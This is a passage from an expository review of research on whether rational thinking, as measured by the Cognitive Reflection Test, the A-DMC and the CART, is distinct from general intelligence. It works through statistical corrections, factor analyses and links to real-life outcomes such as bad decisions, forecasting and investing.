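Bates concluded that the CRT is a test of general intelligence (g), and Meyer and colleagues concluded that it measures a distinct trait. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Bates asked whether the CRT measures anything beyond g. Meyer and colleagues asked whether it predicts more than a mathematics test, which is only a partial measure of g.

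The CRT could predict belief in the paranormal better than the mathematics test, as Meyer and colleagues found, even if it measured only general intelligence. Scores on the mathematics test may also depend on how much algebra people remember from school, and the belief may be related to intelligence but not to algebra. A CRT that measured only general intelligence would also load on the same factor as vocabulary, as Bates found.

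Meyer and colleagues' trick questions do not remove this possibility, because seeing through them takes intelligence even though they need little mathematics. The second-chance results are more of a problem for Bates, since they suggest that noticing an error unprompted differs from being able to correct it. But intelligent people may be better at noticing errors too. Meyer and colleagues have good evidence that reflection is distinct from mathematical skill, but their study did not include an intelligence test, so they could not check whether reflection is also distinct from intelligence.

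Researchers could settle the question by giving the same people a full set of intelligence tests, several reflection tests with and without mathematics, and a varied set of bias problems. If reflection still predicted bias after they controlled for intelligence and corrected the intelligence scores for measurement error, IQ tests would be missing something. Toplak and colleagues came closest to this design, but they used a short intelligence test and did not correct for measurement error. Until someone runs the full study, the best estimate is that the CRT mostly measures intelligence and numerical skill, and that any separate tendency to reflect makes a small contribution.

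Even a clear answer would cover only one kind of error. Every CRT problem has a single correct answer, a tempting wrong one and a solution that needs only school mathematics, unlike the disease problem or the task of grading arguments about abortion. Toplak and colleagues pointed out that the CRT does not measure gaps in mindware either. Bates's result supports the view that the CRT is an intelligence test, but the test is too narrow to measure rationality as a whole. Using a wider set of rationality tests, Burgoyne and colleagues estimated a correlation of .54 between rationality and general intelligence, well below what would be expected if the two were the same.

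## Is rational thinking a separate ability?

Estimates of the correlation between intelligence and rational thinking run from about zero for myside bias to about .70 for a three-hour test of many reasoning skills. A correlation below 1 may mean that rational thinking depends on something intelligence tests leave out, or that the tests measure people too roughly to show how closely the two are related. Researchers have to estimate measurement error before they can attribute the remaining gap to a separate ability.

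### Correcting for noise and narrow samples

Reliability is how consistently a test measures people, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no error). Researchers usually estimate it from a single sitting with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who do well on one question also tend to do well on the others. Tests with more questions are more reliable because lucky and unlucky answers cancel out. Psychologists generally want a reliability of at least .70.

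Noise weakens correlations, since a lucky guess on one test has nothing to do with a lucky guess on another. The standard correction, which goes back to Spearman, is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of .33 between Raven's matrices and their stereotype test, which had problems like the one about Jo. The stereotype test had a reliability of .46 and Raven's had .81. To correct for measurement error, we divide .33 by the square root of the product of these reliabilities (.61), which gives a correlation of .54 and raises the shared variance from 11 to 29 per cent. The same correction raises the correlation between Raven's and the conjunction test from .39 to .52, and that between Raven's and the four-card selection task from .19 to .26.

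The corrected correlations depend on estimates of each test's reliability, and six questions give only a rough estimate. If the true reliability of the stereotype test were .60, the corrected correlation would be .47. The correction also can't make up for a test that is too hard. People solved an average of 0.74 out of ten selection problems, so the test hardly distinguished between most of them.

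Restriction of range has its own correction. If r is the correlation in the sample and u is the population's standard deviation divided by the sample's, then:

corrected correlation = ru ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Frey and Detterman found a correlation of .48 between their students' SAT and Raven's scores. SAT scores in the national survey group varied 1.9 times as much as these students' scores, so the formula gives a corrected correlation of .72, the figure that Frey and Detterman reported. If a typical study of bias finds a correlation of .20 with ability among students whose scores vary two thirds as much as the population's, the corrected figure is .29. Stanovich and West accept both corrections as appropriate, but argue that the correlations still leave room for large gaps between a person's intelligence and their rationality.

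### Why one problem per bias is not enough

Many researchers who study several biases at once give people one problem for each bias and count the right answers. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, reviewed such scores and found them unreliable. The average of the 15 bias problems in Toplak, West and Stanovich's study of the CRT, for example, had a reliability of .484.

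*Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) compared two questionnaires that covered the same 13 biases in different words. Each of the 1,279 participants, mostly Hungarian students, took one version. The total scores had reliabilities of .37 and .23. The wording greatly changed how hard the problems were, as 32 per cent of people avoided the conjunction fallacy in one version and 8 per cent in the other. It also changed which problems correlated with reflection. Avoiding base-rate neglect correlated .23 with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in one version and zero in the other.

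Aczel and colleagues' own rewording could have caused this, so they ran a second experiment with 527 English speakers, using published problems that other researchers had treated as interchangeable. One of the seven biases was insensitivity to sample size, which means trusting a small sample as much as a large one. On the three problems that tested it, 28, 17 and 82 per cent of people avoided the bias. The three questionnaires had reliabilities of .08, .16 and about zero.

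The scoring of some problems also fails to separate the bias being tested from other mistakes. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that luck will even out after a run of wins or losses. In one common test, a slot machine pays out 1 time in 10 and Lori has just won three times in a row. Someone who thinks her chances have gone up gets the same score as someone who thinks they have gone down, although only the second person commits the fallacy.

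Aczel and colleagues' own version has a different flaw. A broker makes a profit on 60 per cent of deals but has just failed nine times in a row, and people choose the chance of success on the next deal from 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent. The answer counted as correct is 60. But if the broker's success rate were still 60 per cent, the chance of nine failures in a row would be only about 1 in 3,800. A sensible manager would therefore suspect that the broker had got worse, and people could not choose an answer below 60.

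Adding questions can make a test more reliable. If the new questions are like the old ones, making a test k times as long changes its reliability from r to kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). The better of the two Hungarian questionnaires would need four times as many problems, 52 in all, to reach a reliability of .70.

But a low alpha does not always mean noise. Someone might consistently resist the sunk-cost error and consistently fall for anchoring. A test with one problem on each would then look like an unreliable measure of one trait, when it is measuring two stable traits. Correcting for "noise" in that case would exaggerate the link between intelligence and each bias. Researchers therefore need several questions on each bias to check first whether each one is a stable trait and then whether the biases go together.

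Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, searched for studies that had measured biases in individuals and found 108, covering 41 biases. Of the 78 studies that asked several questions about a bias, only 14 reported reliability. The table gives the range of these reliability estimates for some biases.

| Bias | Lowest reliability | Highest reliability |
|---|---|---|
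| Base-rate neglect | .46 | .95 |
| Conjunction fallacy | .63 | .78 |
| Four-card selection task | .66 | .86 |
| Outcome bias | .65 | .91 |
| Anchoring | .48 | .77 |
| Belief bias | −.15 | .82 |
| Framing | .17 | .85 |
| Sunk-cost effect | .03 | .76 |

Most reliability estimates were above .70, so researchers can measure many biases about as consistently as a school test measures knowledge. The published figures may be too favourable, since researchers are less likely to write up a poor measure. Measures of framing and the sunk-cost effect were repeatedly unreliable, and Berthet and de Gardelle found no reliability estimate for myside bias. These are three of the biases that Stanovich and West found to be unrelated to ability.

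### Two attempts at a full test

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery (A-DMC) in 2007. Its tests cover resistance to framing, resistance to sunk costs, confidence that matches one's knowledge, consistent judgements of risk, skill in applying a stated rule to a choice, and awareness of what other people consider acceptable. The researchers adapted it from a battery for teenagers, adding questions and replacing a choice between two options with a six-point scale that records how strongly a person leans towards one option or the other.

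These changes helped, but the reliabilities of the separate tests still ranged from .54 to .77. When people took the tests a second time, their two scores correlated only about .50. Burgoyne and colleagues reported that the total score correlated .61 with Raven's matrices and .50 with reading comprehension, so the battery has much in common with an intelligence test.

Part of that overlap may come from the scoring. The A-DMC counts any difference between a person's two answers to a framing problem as bias, in either direction, so careless people look more prone to framing than they are. If less able people answer more carelessly, this will strengthen the link between framing scores and ability. Berthet argues for subtracting the gain rating from the loss rating and keeping the sign, so that careless differences in opposite directions would cancel out.

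Stanovich, West and Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART) in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. The test takes about three hours, and its 20 subtests cover reasoning about probability and statistics, scientific reasoning, resistance to low-effort thinking, and knowledge that helps or harms judgement, such as financial literacy. The subtest points add up to a total that is meant to work like an IQ score.

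The book also describes shorter versions of the test. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the Rationality Quotient* (2017), a reader's summary on a personal site, reports results for a version with only the questions on probability, statistics and scientific reasoning. Scores on it correlated .88 with the full CART, a figure inflated because the full test includes the same questions, and .79 with the rest of the CART. They still predicted scores on the rest when the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and open-minded thinking. The subtests therefore have a lot in common, and the researchers' ability test did not account for all of it.

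That ability test was short and entirely verbal, with analogies, antonyms and a checklist in which people marked the real words. It correlated .695 with the total CART score. This is surprisingly high, given that the CART's designers say IQ tests miss rational thinking, and well above the .20 to .35 that Stanovich and West had given for many reasoning tasks.

The two results are compatible, because adding up scores from many tasks strengthens their correlation with intelligence. Suppose each of 20 subtests correlates .30 with an intelligence test and, on average, .15 with each of the others. The total will then correlate .68 with the intelligence test (6 ÷ √77), because whatever makes a person good or bad at one subtest largely cancels out in the total, while the effect of intelligence adds up. Intelligence can therefore be a good guide to how many mistakes a person will make over three hours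 of testing, even if it is a poor guide to whether they will make a particular one.

Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, argued that the correlation of .695 between the ability test and CART scores refutes the claim that IQ tests ignore rationality. This correlation means that the ability test accounts for 48 per cent of the variance in CART scores, although Ritchie puts the shared variance at over two thirds in one sentence. He expected an even stronger link with a full IQ test and after correcting for measurement error. If both tests had a reliability of .85, the correction would raise the correlation to .82. He also criticised the book for analysing the CART's structure too little and for not showing that the test predicts anything important beyond IQ.

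*Book Review: The Rationality Quotient* (Makay, 2019) was much more favourable, but Makay noted that the CART does not cover confirmation bias, myside bias or the bias blind spot. Intelligence does not protect against myside bias or the blind spot, so a test that included them would probably correlate less with intelligence. Makay also pointed out that the questions on financial literacy and risk depend on the country where people live, and that nobody had settled whether coaching could raise scores.

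### Do the biases have a common factor?

An IQ score can summarise many tests because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. A rationality score is justified only if the same is true of rationality tests. Researchers check this by estimating a latent factor, a trait inferred from what several tests have in common. The tests don't share their noise, so most of it stays out of the factor.

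Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, gave 243 students new measures of anchoring, belief bias, overconfidence, base-rate neglect, outcome bias, the sunk-cost effect and hindsight bias, with many questions on each. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think afterwards that one knew it all along. To measure anchoring, they first asked for an estimate, such as the number of babies born in a country each day. If a student said 2,000, they might later ask whether the number was above or below 3,000 and then ask for a new estimate. If the student then said 2,400, the estimate had moved 40 per cent of the way to the anchor. To measure outcome bias, they had students judge the same ten decisions twice, a week apart, with different outcomes.

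The biases were only weakly related, with an average correlation of .06 between any two. Correcting for measurement error would raise this to about .08, and every measure except the one for hindsight bias had a reliability above .70. In *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (2016), a summary for a philosophy blog, Teovanović therefore argues that measurement error cannot be the main reason for the low correlations. The researchers could extract two weak factors, but not one that covered all seven biases.

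The two factors had an average correlation of only .17 with fluid intelligence and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary). If the students' abilities varied two thirds as much as the population's, correcting for their narrower range would raise the average to .25. The study is the best evidence that many biases are separate from intelligence, but it also suggests they are separate from each other.

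Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, came closer to finding a single factor. In both of their studies, one factor described the results best, but it explained only a modest part of performance on each task. It was most strongly linked to numeracy and to actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view. Some of the measures had low reliability (.17 to .35 for framing), so the factor might be stronger with better tests.

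The number of factors researchers find depends partly on which tasks they choose. Berthet and de Gardelle report that a single factor fit the six A-DMC tests in earlier work, but no longer did when Berthet's group added four more bias tasks. Confirmation bias may not be a single trait either. *On a generality of confirmation bias*, which used nine measures, reports that the tendencies to search for confirming information, give it more weight and remember it better are largely independent.

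### What is left after general intelligence

Burgoyne and colleagues tested whether rationality tests have anything in common beyond intelligence. Their 331 participants took four rationality tests and ten ability tests: three of fluid intelligence, three of working memory and four of attention control, the ability to keep one's mind on a goal and resist distraction. The researchers left one rationality test, which had problems like the one about Maria's skin cancer test, out of the main analysis because more able people did worse on it.

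The remaining three were the stereotype test, the conjunction test and the four-card selection task. Their loadings, which show how strongly each test correlates with the common factor, were .57, .86 and .33. Multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation that the factor predicts between them. For the stereotype and conjunction tests this is .57 × .86 = .49, which matches the observed figure. The match is weak evidence for the factor, because three correlations will nearly always yield three loadings that reproduce them. The selection task is only weakly related to the factor, so "rationality" here mostly means judging which of two statements about a person or event is more probable.

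Burgoyne and colleagues then estimated a general intelligence factor from the ten ability tests, which correlated .54 with the rationality factor. When they forced the correlation to be 1, as it would be if the two were the same trait, the model fitted the data significantly worse.

In another model, each rationality test could depend on both general intelligence and a factor shared only by the rationality tests. The table shows the loadings.

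| Test | General intelligence | Shared by the rationality tests only |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype test | .31 | .48 |
| Conjunction test | .45 | .73 |
| Four-card selection task | .20 | .27 |

General intelligence accounts for .14 of the .49 correlation between the stereotype and conjunction tests (.31 × .45). The other .35 (.48 × .73) comes from whatever else the rationality tests share. This is direct evidence against the view that rationality tests correlate only because they all measure intelligence.

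This result does not show that the shared part is a general capacity for rational thought. Both tests use short stories followed by two statements, and people who have learned some probability theory would do well on both. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that the similar format may have strengthened the factor. Their ability tests covered patterns, letters, numbers and memory but left out reading and vocabulary, which could help people with word problems. The CART's designers had the opposite problem because their ability test was entirely verbal. A full IQ test has both kinds of question and would probably explain more than either study's ability tests did.

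The study also suggests that intelligence may help partly because it goes with better control of attention. The attention tests included the Stroop task and one in which an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen and people have to look the other way to catch a letter before it disappears. Both require people to hold back an automatic response, as does resisting a tempting wrong answer. Working memory correlated .44 with the rationality factor, but only .10 when the researchers accounted for attention control, and a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The correlation for fluid intelligence fell from .56 to .32.

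Burgoyne and colleagues conclude that attention control may matter more than memory capacity for careful reasoning. However, their measures of attention control and fluid intelligence at first correlated so strongly (.93) that they had to drop one of the four attention tests to tell the two apart. Their finding may show only that intelligence explains the link between working memory and rationality.

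Habits of caution may account for some of the remainder. Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive abilities, monitoring, and control explain individual differences in heuristics and biases*, gave 250 people reasoning tests and seven bias tasks. They also measured how sure people tended to feel about their answers and how sure they needed to be before acting on one. People did better on the bias tasks if they had stronger reasoning skills, felt less sure and demanded more certainty. Burgoyne and colleagues report that these three traits fully explained why the tasks correlated. If other researchers confirm this, "rationality" in such tests may be a mixture of intelligence and caution, which would fit Stanovich's claim that thinking dispositions matter.

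### What the correlations mean for one person

Suppose that IQ and rationality scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. A person with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average. People with that IQ have an expected rationality score 2r standard deviations above average, and their scores vary around that point with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The chance that such a person has below-average rationality is therefore the share of the bell curve below −2r ÷ √(1 − r²). If r is .54, that value is −1.08 ÷ 0.84 = −1.28, and the chance is 10 per cent.

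The table compares this figure with two others. A correlation of .20 is typical of a single bias measured in students, and .695 is the figure for the whole CART.

| Correlation | Typical standing in rationality, IQ 130 | Chance of below-average rationality | Chance of being in the top 2 per cent for rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | Above 66 per cent of people | 34 per cent | 5 per cent |
| .54 | Above 86 per cent of people | 10 per cent | 14 per cent |
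| .695 | Above 92 per cent of people | 3 per cent | 20 per cent |

Even at the highest correlation, four out of five people with an IQ of 130 would be less exceptional in rationality than in intelligence. But few of them would be below average in overall rationality. On a single bias, where the correlation with intelligence is low, many very intelligent people do worse than average.

The 10 per cent chance of below-average rationality, calculated from the .54 correlation, is slightly too low, because that correlation is between the underlying traits and an IQ score is only an estimate of general intelligence. If IQ scores correlate .9 with general intelligence, the chance rises to 13 per cent.

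Ranking high also doesn't mean making few mistakes, because the average person makes so many. In Burgoyne and colleagues' study, people got an average of 2.3 of the seven conjunction problems right. Based on the correlation with Raven's scores, someone two standard deviations above the sample's average on Raven's would get about 3.8 right. That is far better than most of the sample, but barely above the 3.5 expected from tossing a coin.

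### Do IQ tests miss something important?

Stanovich argues that rational thinking is a separate ability from intelligence. He cites biases that were unrelated to cognitive ability in between-subjects experiments, and he theorizes that rational thinking needs knowledge and dispositions as well as mental capacity. He also notes that IQ tests don't measure whether someone would think to look for opposing evidence. The gaps between people's IQ and rationality in the table support his position, though less strongly at a correlation of .695 than at .20.

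Timothy Bates takes the opposite view, that rationality is mostly general intelligence plus noise, based on his twin study, in which the CRT behaved like another intelligence test. He told Dolan that he had tested whether rationality was a separate ability because, if it were, people would need new tests to understand and prevent some of their worst mistakes. Ritchie also doubts that rationality is a major gap in intelligence testing, but relies on the CART's correlation with cognitive ability and on Spearman's older argument that any mentally demanding task measures general intelligence to some degree, whatever its content. If so, an IQ test can predict who will answer the Linda question well without including it.

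Ritchie warns against the "jangle" fallacy of assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names. The warning is fair for the total CART score and the CRT, but less convincing for individual biases. Teovanović and colleagues measured anchoring and outcome bias reliably and still found only weak links with intelligence, so their results are hard to explain as just intelligence plus measurement error.

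Another objection, from Stankov (2017) in *Overemphasized “g”*, is that measures of bias should meet the standards for intelligence tests before psychologists accept rationality as an ability. The measures should be reliable, correlate with each other strongly enough to define a single factor, and correlate moderately with intelligence. He relies on a study he ran with Teovanović and Knežević, in which the measures were reliable but met neither of the other standards. Their average correlation with one another was .06, compared with .29 between mental tests in a large survey by the psychologist John Carroll.

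Stankov thinks researchers have paid too much attention to general intelligence, and he would like them to identify new abilities. He suggests that susceptibility to biases may reflect a blend of ability and personality, or narrow skills that matter mainly in business and economic decisions.

Ritchie objects that rationality is too strongly linked with intelligence to be new, whereas Stankov objects that the link is too weak for rationality to be an ability. They are talking about different tasks. Much of the CART consists of problems about probability, statistics and scientific evidence, which have right answers that people can work out. Stankov's measures also cover errors such as an estimate drifting towards an irrelevant number, which people cannot see in their own answers.

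Stanovich's theory never required a single factor, so the lack of one does not refute it. If avoiding a bias depends on knowing the relevant rule, noticing when it is needed and overriding a first answer, people should avoid some biases but not others. The lack of a single factor does weaken the case for a rationality quotient. A total score can still be useful, as a driving test is useful even though steering and knowing the road signs are different skills. But it is a poor guide to which mistakes a person will make, and two people with the same total could need different help.

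On this evidence, IQ tests seem to miss several separate habits and pieces of knowledge rather than one ability. Reliabilities and factor analyses can't show whether these are important enough to deserve their own test. Ritchie argues that a new test should predict important outcomes beyond what IQ already predicts, but Stanovich, West and Toplak say in their preface that they were not concerned with showing this for the CART.

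## Intelligence, rational thinking and decisions in real life

Ritchie's demand that a new test predict important outcomes beyond IQ applies to all research on rational thinking. Psychologists study the disease problem and the bat-and-ball problem because they assume that people who fail such problems also make worse choices about money, health and work. To check this, researchers need to measure how well people's decisions turn out, and they most often use a list of misfortunes.

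### Bankruptcy, sunburn and missed flights

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published the Decision Outcomes Inventory (DOI) in 2007 alongside their battery of decision tasks, the A-DMC. It lists 41 bad outcomes that can follow from poor decisions, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy, and people mark those they have experienced in the past ten years. Most items have a filter question, so that missing a flight, for example, counts only for people who have taken a plane. The score depends on the share of possible bad outcomes that a person has avoided. In some versions rare outcomes count for more, on the assumption that they are more serious.

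The three researchers gave the A-DMC and the DOI to 360 adults in Pittsburgh. People who did better on the decision tasks reported fewer bad outcomes. The correlation was .29, according to *Adult Decision Making Competence*, a guide to the battery from UBC's Sauder business school, so the two measures share about 8 per cent of their variance.

A bad outcome does not always result from a bad decision. Divorce, for example, may be the best way out of an unhappy marriage, or the other person's choice. In *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015) therefore examined the Pittsburgh data item by item and found that 33 of the 41 outcomes were less common in the half of the sample with higher A-DMC scores. The two outcomes that were significantly more common in that half were owing more than $5,000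 on credit cards and getting lost while driving. The better decision makers may have owed more because lenders offered them more credit.

Poorer people did much worse on the A-DMC (a correlation of −.52), and poverty causes some of the misfortunes on the list whatever a person decides. When the researchers controlled for age and social class, about three quarters of the items were still linked to A-DMC scores in the same direction, though most of the links became weaker. Good decision making seemed to help most with avoiding eviction, foreclosure, suspension from school, quitting a job after a week and getting five or more speeding tickets.

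Age predicted bad outcomes better than A-DMC scores did. Older people reported fewer bad outcomes, although they did no better on the A-DMC overall because they are worse at applying a stated rule to a choice but better at ignoring sunk costs. Fluid intelligence declines with age, but Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff suggest in *Decision-Making Competence* (2020) that experience and a calmer attitude to losses can make up for some of the decline.

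### What is left after controlling for intelligence

A-DMC scores correlate .61 with Raven's matrices, so the battery might predict outcomes only because it measures intelligence. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that A-DMC scores still predicted outcomes after controlling for Raven's scores, reading comprehension, social class and demographics. They take this as a sign that the battery measures skills beyond intelligence.

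As with the Cognitive Reflection Test, measurement error could produce the same result. Suppose the battery measured only intelligence, and that true intelligence correlated .75 with the battery, .80 with Raven's and .35 with good outcomes. The battery would then correlate .60 with Raven's and .26 with outcomes, close to the real figures. It would still correlate .12 with outcomes after controlling for Raven's. Also controlling for a reading test would shrink that correlation but not remove it.

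The results for individual tasks also give little support to the idea that avoiding biases is what matters. In the 2007 study, the tasks' correlations with the DOI ranged from .03 for resistance to framing to .26 for applying decision rules. In the decision-rules task, people read a rule such as "choose the player with the highest average rating" and find the matching product in a table. This task is the most like an ordinary reasoning test, and it correlates more strongly with fluid intelligence than resistance to sunk costs does.

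Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) reported a longer follow-up in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, using data from a study of drug abuse in families that tracked children from about age 11 to age 30. The 146 people in their analysis took a teenage version of the battery at 19 and the A-DMC at 30. The two scores correlated at .50, or .33 after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. Some of what the battery measures is therefore stable over 11 years, and the ability tests do not fully account for it.

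The battery predicted behaviour much less well. In the larger group of 524 people who took the teenage version, competence at 19 correlated −.33 with delinquency and −.29 with the number of sexual partners. Controlling for ability reduced these correlations to −.14 and −.16. Across all the risky behaviours studied, competence added at most about 2.6 per cent to the variance that ability explained. Participants had taken the ability tests in childhood, about eight years earlier, so controlling for their scores probably didn't remove the full effect of intelligence.

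Most of these behaviours also came before the decision test. Mothers reported delinquency when their children were about 14, so poor decision making at 19 cannot have caused it. Only alcohol and cannabis use at 22 came later. Competence was weakly linked to less cannabis use (−.15) and more alcohol use (.10), but neither link was significant after the researchers controlled for ability.

### Personality, job satisfaction and grades

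The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is an even weaker predictor of bad outcomes than the A-DMC. Juanchich, Dewberry and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts real-life decision outcomes*, gave the CRT and a British version of the DOI to 384 adults. Scores on the two had a correlation of .14, which means they shared 2 per cent of their variance. After the researchers controlled for five personality traits and ten decision-making styles, the link was no longer significant (p = .076). Conscientious people had better outcomes and extraverted people had worse ones, but all 16 predictors together explained only 11 per cent of the variance.

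Sinayev and Peters found that numerical ability accounted for the link between the CRT and people's reports of their own finances.

The Croatian research that found a weak common factor behind cognitive biases also compared this factor with real-life outcomes. *Decision-making skills and styles as predictors of managerial performance* (Erceg, 2023), a thesis that reprints the research, gives the results for 210 adults, of whom 183 completed both parts. The rationality factor correlated only .05 with having fewer bad outcomes on an 18-item DOI. Given the sample size, the true correlation could be as high as about .20, but one as high as the .29 found in Pittsburgh is unlikely. More rational people were slightly more satisfied with their jobs (.18) and careers (.19).

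Erceg and colleagues also asked one to three of each participant's friends or colleagues to rate the quality of the participant's decisions, which avoids relying on self-reports. The ratings correlated .11 with the rationality factor, which was not significant, and .19 with actively open-minded thinking. The sample took no intelligence test apart from the CRT, so the researchers could not check whether rationality predicted anything beyond what IQ predicts.

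In later work, Erceg found that managers who scored higher on open-minded thinking got better ratings for their decisions from the people who worked for them. The two studies covered 250 managers and 525 of their subordinates. But subordinates may give high ratings to a boss who listens to them, even if the boss's decisions are no better.

Grimm and Richter (2024), in *Rational thinking as a general cognitive ability*, report a more favourable result. They gave 299 people four tests, covering cognitive reflection, belief bias, denominator neglect and disjunctive reasoning, which means working through every possibility. In a well-known disjunctive problem, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though many people say there is not enough information. If Anne is married, she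 is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

In Grimm and Richter's sample of 191 university students, rational thinking predicted academic success beyond fluid intelligence. Grades are a sounder measure of outcomes than people's memories of their misfortunes. But fluid intelligence is only part of what an IQ test measures, and the tests of rational thinking also draw on mathematical and verbal skills that help in exams. Salgado, Otero and Moscoso found that the Cognitive Reflection Test added only a little to a general intelligence test in predicting job performance. Rational thinking might likewise have added less to the prediction of academic success if Grimm and Richter had used a broader ability test.

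### Estimating one's own lifespan

Other researchers have studied whether intelligence itself improves judgement outside the laboratory. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, describes a study by Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath. Dawson used a survey of people over 50 in England, in which 3,946 participants gave up to nine interviews between 2002 and 2019. At each interview, they estimated their chance of living to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared their answers with official life tables and treated the difference as their error.

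People who scored higher on a set of memory, number and language tests made smaller errors. Each additional standard deviation of IQ was associated with errors nearly 20 per cent smaller. As an illustration, if the typical error at an IQ of 100 were 25 percentage points, it would be about 20 points at an IQ of 115 and 16 at 130. Intelligent people can therefore have a real advantage and still be far from accurate.

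Less intelligent people erred towards both optimism and pessimism, whereas Dawson had expected them to be too optimistic. Their answers to the same question also varied more from one interview to the next. Much of the error that intelligence reduced here was therefore noise rather than a bias towards one kind of answer.

The accuracy of people's lifespan estimates could depend on something that goes with intelligence, such as a wealthy upbringing. Dawson controlled for health, wealth, education and parents' social position, and then used Mendelian randomisation. This method treats inheritance a little like a randomised experiment, because children receive a random half of each parent's genes and some get more of the variants associated with high IQ than others. Dawson found that people with more of these variants judged their lifespans better, which means that intelligence is a cause of better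 judgement if the variants affect judgement only through intelligence. Genetic scores for education also predicted accuracy, but less strongly.

The condition that genes act only through intelligence is hard to guarantee. The same variants may affect health or personality, and parents who carry them may also raise their children differently. Life tables also give only the average for a group. A man with serious heart disease who thinks he has little chance of reaching 75 may be right, but his answer would count as an error when compared with the table. If illness is more common among people with lower IQ scores, their estimates will look worse than they are. Controlling for health reduces this problem, but survey questions about health miss a lot of what people know about themselves.

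Dawson's early results suggest that intelligent people also act on their estimates of how long they will live. Those who expected to live longer saved more for retirement, but there was no such link among people with low IQ scores.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasts of public events allow a stricter test than life tables, which are an indirect standard, because everyone can see what happened. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics and economics and could change them as news came in.

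The researchers marked the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance gets (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08 if it happens and (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50 per cent gets 0.5.

In 2015 Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events. The best forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-minded thinking. Training in probability, working in a team, spending more time on each question and revising forecasts often also helped. Because most of the volunteers were already above average in intelligence, the study probably understates how much intelligence matters.

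Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that ordinary volunteer forecasters scored higher on intelligence tests than about 70 per cent of the population, and the top 2 per cent of forecasters scored higher than about 80 per cent. These scores correspond to IQs of about 108 and 113, so exceptional forecasting did not require an exceptional IQ. Tetlock estimates that a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving predicted membership of the top group about three times as strongly as intelligence did. Part of this difference may come from effort, because people who revise their forecasts every few days have newer information than those who answer once, whatever their skill at reasoning. The result still supports Stanovich's view that good judgement depends partly on what people habitually do with their ability.

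### Knowing about money and managing it

Intelligence is strongly linked to financial literacy, the knowledge of topics such as compound interest, inflation and spreading investments. *The association between intelligence and financial literacy* (Callis, Gerrans and colleagues, 2023) combined 64 results covering 62,194 people and estimated a correlation of .62 after correcting for measurement error. The correlation was .69 for numeracy and .48 for fluid intelligence. General knowledge and mathematical knowledge fully accounted for the link with fluid intelligence, which suggests that more intelligent people know more about money because they have learned more.

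This evidence covers only what people know, because Callis and colleagues left out studies that measured financial behaviour or outcomes. They note that feelings and motivation also affect whether people stick to a budget.

Nearly every man in Finland takes an intelligence test when he is called up for military service. The economists Mark Grinblatt, Matti Keloharju and Juhani Linnainmaa linked two decades of these scores to records of share trading. Investors with higher scores chose and timed their trades better. They were also less prone to the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gone up and keep those that have gone down, which resembles the sunk-cost effect. Because the findings come from records of actual trades, they do not depend on investors' memory or honesty.

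A popular story about American Mensa's investment club shows that clever people can invest badly, but not that they invest worse than others. The club is said to have earned about 2.5 per cent a year over 15 years in which the US stock market returned about 15 per cent. The story comes from a magazine article about that one club, and nobody compared the club with similar clubs of people with average IQ scores.

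### Comparing the two bodies of evidence

The next table sets out the main correlations. Positive numbers mean that better thinking went with a better outcome.

| What researchers compared | Correlation | After controls | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-DMC and fewer bad outcomes, Pittsburgh | .29 | Smaller but significant (intelligence, social class) | People's own reports |
| Competence at 19 and less delinquency | .33 | .14 (ability) | Mothers' reports |
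| CRT and fewer bad outcomes, Britain | .14 | .09, not significant (personality, decision styles) | People's own reports |
| Rationality factor and fewer bad outcomes, Croatia | .05 | Not tested | People's own reports |
| Rationality factor and good decisions, Croatia | .11 | Not tested | Friends' and colleagues' ratings |
| Intelligence and financial literacy | .62 (corrected for error) | Not applicable | Knowledge tests |

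The evidence for intelligence looks stronger, but it depends on the outcome. Intelligence can be expected to correlate highly with financial literacy, because a financial literacy test, like an IQ test, has right answers that people can learn. Bankruptcy and divorce are also affected by luck, other people and poverty, and intelligence does not predict them well either. Erceg and colleagues found that none of their measures of cognitive ability was meaningfully related to scores on the Decision Outcomes Inventory (DOI).

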